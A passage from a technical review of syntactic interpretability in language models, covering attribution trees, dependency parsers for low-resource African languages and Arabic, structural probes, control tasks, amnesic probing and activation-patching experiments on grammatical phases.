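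|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | none | −0.567 | −0.017 | 0.383 | −0.2 |
| Owen value | [not [very good]] | −0.65 | 0.025 | 0.425 | −0.2 |
| Owen value | [[not very] good] | −0.525 | 0.025 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| *LS-Tree* | [not [very good]] | −0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| *LS-Tree* | [[not very] good] | −0.275 | −0.075 | 0.375 | 0.025 |

The model is the same in every row, but the LS-Tree score of *not* almost halves when the tree changes. Owen values change less and add up to the correct total for both trees.

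The classifier from the section on faithfulness is a harder test. Its output for *not cheap but good* depends only on *not* and *good*, which the parse ((not cheap) (but good)) puts in different constituents.

With this tree, the Owen value gives *not* 0.4 and the other three words 0, so *cheap* correctly gets no credit. SyntaxShap also gives 0 to any word that never changes the output. LS-Tree gives *not*, *cheap* and *but* 0.11 each, and *good* −0.29. It cannot distinguish *not* from *cheap* because it runs the model only on the whole review and on each constituent, never on *not* and *good* without *cheap*.

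The reply to the objection is therefore sound for word scores from the Owen value but wrong for those from LS-Tree. It is weaker for group scores from any method. The Owen value of *not cheap* is 0.4, which is as misleading about the price as the phrase's deletion score was. If PartitionSHAP used the same tree and stopped at this group, it would give *cheap* half the credit.

These studies don't show whether grammatical groups make explanations more faithful. A fair test would run the same method with the parser's tree and with random trees of the same shape. Amara and colleagues compared SyntaxShap only with other methods. Rymarski and colleagues compared several linguistic groupings with single tokens, but not with random groups of the same size. Some of the gains could come from using larger units or fewer combinations, regardless of the grammar.

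### Parsers for languages with small treebanks

Parser-based methods also depend on the parser's accuracy. spaCy is less accurate outside English, and Amara and colleagues recommend SyntaxShap only for English sentences without convoluted grammar. Accuracy in languages with little annotated text matters most when choosing between parser-based and parser-free trees.

*AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026) introduces dependency treebanks for nine African languages, annotated by native speakers. Of several parsers trained on these treebanks, Stanza, which does not use a transformer, did best on average. The table shows its UAS and its labelled attachment score (LAS), the share of words with both the right head and the right relation type.

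| Language | Annotated sentences | UAS (%) | LAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1,158 | 92.8 | 81.3 |
| Swahili | 1,491 | 89.7 | 84.6 |
| Runyankore | 968 | 86.7 | 80.7 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1,378 | 86.6 | 79.0 |
| Wolof | 921 | 85.2 | 80.0 |
| Yorùbá | 1,028 | 85.0 | 79.2 |
| isiXhosa | 464 | 82.6 | 77.1 |
| Naija (Nigerian Pidgin) | 1,356 | 82.5 | 77.3 |
| Efik | 800 | 68.8 | 58.3 |

The UAS averages 84.4%, so a ten-word sentence has between one and two wrong heads on average. That is well below the 95% or so that the best parsers reach in English, but annotators disagree too. Two annotators working independently chose the same head for 82.2% of words in Kinyarwanda and 88.6% in Efik. In the table, only Efik's parser makes far more mistakes than the disagreement between annotators would suggest.

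A wrong head can matter more in one explanation method than in another. In SyntaxShap, it may move a word and everything that depends on it to another level, which also changes the groups for other words. Mistakes in the type of relation don't affect any of the methods in this section.

The best kind of parser depends on the size of the treebank. Guan, Buzaaba and Fellbaum (2026), in *Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum*, trained two LSTM-based and two transformer-based parsers on twelve languages, including seven of the nine in AfriSUD. With 10,000 French training sentences, the better transformer had a UAS of 97.3%, compared with 95.5% for the better LSTM. With 369 sentences of isiXhosa, the LSTM was ahead, at 81.7% compared with 76.8%. They estimate that the transformers catch up at between 840 and 1,340 training sentences, depending on the model. Rich morphology added to the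 transformers' disadvantage even after allowing for treebank size, but that estimate is strongly influenced by isiXhosa, which has the smallest treebank and the most varied word forms.

This comparison may favor the LSTM because its input included part-of-speech tags from the treebank, which the transformers apparently did not receive. Those tags would not be available for new text. The isiXhosa test set also has only 46 sentences.

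### Prompting a large model to parse

A large language model can parse a sentence if a prompt asks it to list each word's head. This needs no training, which makes it appealing for languages without a treebank. On AfriSUD, Buzaaba and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an average UAS of 65.8% without examples and 73.0% with five example sentences, compared with 84.4% for Stanza. The gap in LAS was larger, with Gemini reaching 59.2% with examples and Stanza 77.5%. In some constructions typical of the AfriSUD languages, such as chains of verbs, Gemini found the right head in about half of the cases but never named the relation correctly.

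Prompting works much better in Arabic, which has more text online and larger treebanks. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (Adel, Alhafni and Habash, 2026) compares four large models with CamelParser, a specialised Arabic parser. The table gives each system's UAS on the same test sentences, already divided into the treebank's units.

| System | Without examples (%) | With ten similar examples (%) |
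|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 43.0 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-Next | 40.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CamelParser 2.1 (trained on the treebank) | 91.7 | – |

The right-hand column requires a treebank. For each test sentence, Adel and colleagues searched more than 9,000 annotated sentences for the ten with the most similar spelling, and over the whole test set they used 67% of the collection. Choosing dissimilar examples brought almost no benefit. Prompting was also at least 1,000 times slower than the specialised tools and cost more than $200 for the test sets.

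On raw text, where the system must also split words into the treebank's units, UAS fell to 88.1% for Gemini and 88.5% for CamelParser. More than half of Gemini's splitting errors were tokens that did not occur in the input, including English words. An explanation method would have to discard such output, because it needs a tree over exactly the words the language model received.

Both studies used weaker models than those available now, so their figures probably understate what prompting can do. The difference between Arabic and the African languages is still a reason not to expect results for a well-documented language to carry over to one with little text online.

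### Free word order and unseen languages

Parsers can adapt to free word order more directly than explanation trees can. In *CSSL*, Ray, Sandhan and colleagues (2024) added a second training objective to a transformer-based parser. The objective moves a sentence's vector towards that of a shuffled copy and away from those of other sentences, so the parser learns to rely less on position. In Sanskrit, where poets reorder words to fit the metre, UAS rose from 89.6% to 91.9%. Across Sanskrit and six other languages with rich morphology, the average gain was about 3 points.

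Removing word position information altogether made the Sanskrit parser much worse, at 80.8%. The new objective also raised UAS in English by about 1 point, so some of the gain may be unrelated to free word order.

A parser trained on other languages can be used for a language without a treebank. Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B to parse 17 languages in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format*, then tested it on ten further treebanks. Its UAS was 92.4% in Greek and 89.6% in Swedish, which have relatives or close neighbours among the training languages, but only 72.9% in Hindi and 67.9% in Turkish.

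Turkish allows a comparison with parser-free trees, although the studies used different sentences and annotation conventions:

| Source of the tree | Score (%) | Turkish treebank used in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information in multilingual BERT (Hoover and colleagues) | 48 (UUAS) | no |
| Linking neighbouring words (Hoover and colleagues) | 55 (UUAS) | no |
| Parser trained on 17 other languages (Matsuda and colleagues) | 67.9 (UAS) | no |
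| LSTM parser (Guan and colleagues) | 76.0 (UAS) | yes |
| Parser trained with shuffled sentences (Ray and colleagues) | 78.2 (UAS) | yes |
| Transformer parser (Guan and colleagues) | 82.9 (UAS) | yes |

The parsers score higher even though UUAS is the more lenient measure. Even the parser trained without a Turkish treebank is 13 points ahead of linking neighbours. If the goal is grammatical structure, a borrowed parser is the better choice in Turkish, despite its mistakes.

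Turkish has plenty of text for a model like Gemma to learn from, but Efik is closer to the languages for which people hope to use parser-free trees. Even a parser trained on Efik gets almost a third of the heads wrong. A multilingual model trained on little Efik text is unlikely to contain good trees for it either, but nobody appears to have measured this.

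## Reading structure from hidden states with a probe

A parser builds its tree from the sentence, independently of the language model. A probe instead predicts a property from the language model's hidden states, after training on examples annotated by people or a parser. Early probes predicted one label per word, such as its part of speech. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the structural probe, which recovers a whole dependency tree.

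### How the structural probe works

The probe relies on syntactic distance, the number of links between two words in the dependency tree. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, because words at distance 1 are linked. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an introduction to the method, gives the example *The chef who ran to the store was out of food*. Here *store* is next to *was* in the sentence but four links away from it in the tree, while *chef* is one link away.

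The hypothesis is that some part of a model's word vectors encodes these distances. The vectors also encode much else, so the probe needs a learned matrix B to filter out the rest.

1. Run the language model and take each word's vector h from one layer. If a word has several tokens, average their vectors.
2. Multiply each vector by B, which turns several thousand numbers into, for example, 64.
3. Compute the squared distance between each pair of words, d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².
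4. Adjust B, but not the language model, to minimise the average over all training sentences of (1 / n²) Σ | syntactic distance(i, j) − d(i, j) |, where n is the number of words.
5. For a new sentence, join the closest pair of words, then the next closest, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. The result is the minimum spanning tree.

Step 3 needs squared distances because ordinary distances can't always equal the number of links between words. In *I prefer a morning flight*, for example, *flight* is linked to *prefer*, *a* and *morning*. If linked words were 1 apart and these three words were 2 apart from one another, *flight* would have to lie halfway between *prefer* and *a* and also halfway between *prefer* and *morning*, which would put *a* and *morning* at the same point. But if each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others,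 then by Pythagoras the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them.

A trained probe only approximates this. The squared distances below are hypothetical.

| Pair | Links between them | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| I – prefer | 1 | 1.00 |
| a – flight | 1 | 1.00 |
| morning – flight | 1 | 1.00 |
| prefer – flight | 1 | 1.44 |
| prefer – a | 2 | 1.00 |
| a – morning | 2 | 2.00 |
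| prefer – morning | 2 | 2.44 |
| I – flight | 2 | 2.44 |
| I – a | 3 | 2.00 |
| I – morning | 3 | 3.44 |

The errors add up to 3.76. Counting each pair in both directions and dividing by 5² gives a loss of 0.30. The four pairs at 1.00 already connect all five words, so the tree links *prefer* to its neighbour *a* instead of to *flight*. Three of the four links are correct, so the UUAS is 0.75.

The distances do not show which word of a linked pair is the head. To find the head, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix so that the squared length of a word's vector, once multiplied by the matrix, matches the word's depth in the tree. The deeper word of a pair is the dependent.

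They found suitable matrices for BERT and for ELMo, an older LSTM-based model, but not for the simpler vectors they used for comparison. More recent models give usable trees too. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) trained structural probes on 13 autoregressive models and reached a peak UUAS of 56% to 67% on English web text, depending on the model. That is well above the 40% to 49% from linking neighbouring words in the English samples described earlier, though those samples contain different sentences.

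The probe doesn't need a parser to analyse a new sentence, but its matrix is learned from a treebank, so it can't be trained for a language without annotated data. Tree projections and StructLens also build trees from hidden vectors, but they don't learn from a treebank. Chen and Chin used the English Web Treebank, which people annotated by hand, while other researchers train probes on the output of a parser. A treebank large enough to train a probe can also train a parser, which will usually produce better trees, so the reason to use a probe is to learn about the language model.

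### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe with enough capacity and training data could learn to parse from any vectors that identify the words. High accuracy would then reflect the probe's training more than the language model's.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking probes with a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence. For example, *flight* might always be labelled a preposition. No language model can have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

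Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo's first layer for parts of speech. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes did equally well on the real labels, but the large network did almost as well on the random ones. Making it smaller barely reduced its accuracy on the real labels and more than tripled its selectivity. Dropout, the most common way to limit a probe's capacity, did not help consistently.

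The problem is worse for dependencies. The control task randomly assigns each word a fixed rule: it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer found the right head for 92.3% of words in real trees and 93.0% in the control task.

Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the language model. A probe on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than one on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). The first layer's accuracy may be higher only because its vectors make each word easier to recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a basic check on probes.

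The structural probe is linear, which makes it less likely to memorise its training labels. But even the linear part-of-speech probe memorised most of the random labels, so the structural probe may still be learning the structure in training instead of reading it from the hidden states.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that smaller probes are better. They define probing as estimating how much information the vectors R carry about a property T:

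I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the vectors are known. A probe's error is never lower than this remaining uncertainty. If a property has 1 bit of uncertainty and a weak probe leaves 0.6 bits, the vectors carry at least 0.4 bits of information about it. If a stronger probe leaves 0.2 bits, they carry at least 0.8. The strongest probe therefore gives the best estimate, and on this view learning the task is the same as finding the structure.

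They add that BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so the vectors cannot carry more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. BERT's vectors gave more information about parts of speech than the identity of the word alone in only five of the eleven languages tested. For the labels of dependency links, the gain was at most 12%.

The argument is sound, and any good parser shows that the tree can be recovered from the sentence. But Hewitt and Manning asked a different question, which was whether a model represents the tree in a form that a simple calculation can extract. Limiting the probe makes sense for that purpose. Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that researchers need a more formal definition of how easily a property can be extracted. Without one, the choice of limit is partly arbitrary.

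### Word distance, depth and distracting nouns

A selective probe may still use shortcuts. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, looked for shortcuts in probes for Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. They used the structural probe and an extension called the polar probe, which also predicts the direction and type of each link. They trained the probes on 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank and tested them on ordinary text and on 80,000 sentences generated from templates.

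The distance between the words mattered most. In sentences such as *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly.

Links deep in the tree were also harder to recover. The probes did no better at a depth of ten in ordinary text than a tree built from the model's raw vectors without training. The predictability of the words had little effect, which suggests that the probes do not simply pick up familiar word combinations.

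Distance and depth can have opposite effects. In *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves*, the innermost subject and verb, *fox* and *protects*, are the deepest in the tree but are next to each other. The probes did better on this pair than on the outer ones.

A single distracting noun caused errors even in short sentences. In *the mouse by the cat moves*, the polar probe tended to link *moves* to both *mouse* and *cat*, and wrong analyses outnumbered correct ones. It made more errors when the verb agreed in number with both nouns, and when the verb had the wrong form for its subject. The errors were somewhat less severe in BERT, which can use the words on both sides of a given word.

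*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* showed a few sentences in which subject and verb stayed close despite several nouns between them. The larger test gives less favourable results, at least for the autoregressive models.

The probe may not cause all the errors. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data join neighbouring words, which would bias the probe towards short links. The models might also store syntax in a form that no linear probe can read, or not represent these links accurately. Accuracy alone doesn't show which of these causes is responsible. The probes still found links far more accurately than the raw vectors or a rule based on word distance, so their trees reflect more than a preference for neighbouring words.

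### Encoded structure and used structure

A model's hidden states could encode a syntax tree that has no effect on its predictions. To test this, researchers remove the information the probe reads and check whether the model's predictions get worse.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether BERT uses a property to predict words. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's hidden states, deletes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until a new classifier can only guess the most common label. The altered hidden states then go to the layer that predicts words. As a control, the method deletes the same number of random directions. The results count as evidence that BERT uses the property only if deleting it hurts word prediction more than deleting random directions does.

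Probes could read where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Phrase boundaries make up a constituent tree, so a probe can read syntactic structure that BERT's word-prediction layer does not depend on. That structure may still matter earlier in the network.

Removing dependency labels, such as subject and object, gave a more dramatic result, but it depended on the removal method. Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 directions from vectors with only 768 entries. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with two gentler methods, each of which deleted only 41 directions. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, found by comparing the average vector for that label with the average for all the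 others. LEACE provably removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the labels.

The table shows BERT's accuracy, in per cent, at predicting words that appear in its input. Before any removal, accuracy was about 94%.

| Property removed | Removal method | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase starts | repeated classifiers | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Dependency labels | repeated classifiers | 7.1 | 12.3 |
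| Dependency labels | repeated classifiers, 2025 rerun | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Dependency labels | mean projection | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Dependency labels | LEACE | 86.8 | 93.7 |

In the rerun of the original method, random deletion reduced accuracy more than deleting the labels did, so the method failed its control. With the gentler methods, removing the labels lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, and random removal lowered it by less than one. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model, accuracy recovered fully. This is good evidence that BERT uses dependency labels to predict words, but the structural probe reads tree distances, not labels.

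In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested the distances indirectly. If a probe's trees reflect a model's command of grammar, models with better trees should make better grammatical choices. They trained the structural probe and two other syntactic probes on 32 models, using a parser's analysis of the Penn Treebank. They then used BLiMP, a test with 67,000 pairs of English sentences, to measure how often each model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability.

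Across the 32 models, UUAS explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and the relation was not statistically significant. The other two probes did no better. Among 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words such as *themselves* with their antecedents showed a significant relation. That result may be due to chance, because a control probe for word meanings rather than syntax predicted accuracy on a different grammatical phenomenon.

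They also checked individual sentences in four difficult sets. In three of them, most models either made the wrong choice when the probe found the link that should decide it, or made the right choice when the probe missed that link, in about 40% to 60% of cases. Two unrelated coin flips would disagree about as often.

This is evidence against using UUAS as a measure of grammatical ability. It doesn't show that the models make no use of the encoded trees, since Agarwal and colleagues did not alter them. They report that Tucker, Qian and Levy did so in 2021, using a probe to edit vectors. The edits changed the models' behaviour in predictable ways, but the effects were not consistent across models and probes. One reason for caution, given in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), is that interventions learned from data can overfit and need testing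 on unfamiliar kinds of sentence.

Narrower interventions have worked better. According to Graichen and colleagues, Ferrando and Costa-jussà located the parts of Gemma 2B that handle subject-verb agreement. When they pushed the activations for Spanish inputs towards those for English ones, the predicted verb switched between singular and plural. This shows that the model uses one grammatical relation, but not that it uses a whole tree.

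### Phases in thirteen models

Chen and Chin used the structural probe to look for structure that its training trees do not contain. Their hypothesis comes from Minimalism, a theory of grammar associated with Noam Chomsky. In this theory, a phase is a part of a sentence, such as a clause with a tensed verb, that the grammar completes as a unit. Once a phase is complete, the rest of the sentence can no longer interact with most of its contents.

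They built 1,000 sets of three questions and measured the probe's distance between the second subject (*him* or *he*) and its verb. The two words are directly linked in each question's dependency tree. The table shows the typical change in this distance from the first question, as a range across models.

| Question | Words from subject to verb | Change in probe distance |
|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | 1 | – |
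| What did she expect him to eat? | 2 | +0.08 to +0.31 |
| What did she think he ate? | 1 | −0.10 to −0.29 |

The directions were the same in all 13 models, which come from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families and have 1 to 27 billion parameters. The distance in the first question was about 2 to 3, so the effects are modest.

Word distance can explain the increase in the second question, where *to* stands between subject and verb, but not the decrease in the third. Chen and Chin attribute the decrease to the phase that surrounds *he ate*, assuming that a model represents words in the same phase more similarly. The theory does not cover vectors. It also places another boundary between subject and verb in both the second and third questions, which should make their vectors less similar. The prediction therefore holds only if the surrounding phase has the stronger effect.

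To control for the meaning of the main verb, they used *expect* in both *What did she expect he ate?* and *What did she expect him to eat?* The distance was larger in the second question in all 13 models, but word distance also predicts this. In four of the models, the distance in *What did she expect he ate?* was no longer smaller than in the questions with *see*.

The stronger test used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. While a model processed *What did she expect him to eat?*, Chen and Chin replaced its vector for *expect* with the vector for a verb like *think* from a matching question. The text stayed the same, so word distance and verb forms could not explain any change. The theory predicts that the probe distance from *what* to *him* will grow and the probe distance from *him* to *eat* will shrink, and that the reverse swap will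 have the opposite effect.

All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. If each direction were a coin flip, about one model in 16 would do this. The changes were typically between 0.2 and 0.6, while swapping in a verb of the same type usually changed the distances much less. Two models showed the wrong change for *what* and *him* in both swaps, and three showed the wrong change for *him* and *eat* in one swap. Chen and Chin have no explanation for these exceptions.

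The experiment shows that changing the main verb's vector changes how the models represent the clause after the verb. But all the measurements are distances computed with the probe, and Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' word predictions depend on this change. The experiment used only English sentences.

### What the research has covered

The evidence in Graichen and colleagues' review is narrow. Of the articles it covers, 69% study only English and 91% include it, so claims about probes for languages with rich morphology or free word order rest on few studies. The review also finds that 59% of the articles study only masked models, 28% study only autoregressive models, and only 13% compare the two.

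The review sorts methods into tests of a model's output, probes, and studies of its internal mechanisms. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, most often from the middle layers. Graichen and colleagues caution that journals and conferences may favour positive results.

The high success rate is also less informative than it looks, because probing studies report about the same rate for every phenomenon, while models handle some much better than others. Models' median BLiMP accuracy is above 85% for agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that also involve meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to. If probes measured how well a model handles each phenomenon, their results should vary too.

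Researchers have become more careful, though interventions are still rare. The number of probing studies on masked models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of the method.

### Probes and explanation trees

| | Structural probe | Explanation tree |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation needed | a treebank for training | none to build the tree, a treebank to check it |
| What the tree describes | vectors in one layer | one prediction |
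| Evidence of use | none without an intervention | the scores measure changes in the output |
| Accuracy on distant words | low | low |

Explanation trees need less annotation than the probe, but this is an advantage only where no treebank exists. In English, training the probe gives better results. Perturbed Masking had the best undirected score from a language model without full annotated trees, 52.1%, and it still needed the root word from the treebank. Neither approach comes close to the accuracy of a trained parser.

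A probe's tree also doesn't depend on any particular prediction. For *not very good*, an accurate probe links both *not* and *very* to *good*, whether a sentiment classifier built on the model labels the phrase positive or negative. The probe's tree therefore doesn't show which of the two words decided the rating. An explanation tree can show this, though its groups may change with the class being explained.

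The main argument for explanation trees is that they give evidence of the structure a model uses, and Jumelet and Zuidema argue that interactions reveal structure more directly than probes do. Words can't have an interaction score unless they affect the output, but the score shows only that the model combines the words, not that it builds the groups in the tree. Merging rules return a tree even if the model just adds up word scores, much as a probe may return a tree that the model ignores.

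Deleting a probed direction shows whether a type of information matters on average over many sentences, while deleting words shows what matters in one sentence. An experiment could combine the two by removing the tree information that the probe finds for a single input and checking whether the interaction scores between linked words shrink. If they did, the model would be using its encoded structure to combine those words, which neither a probe's accuracy nor an interaction score can establish alone.
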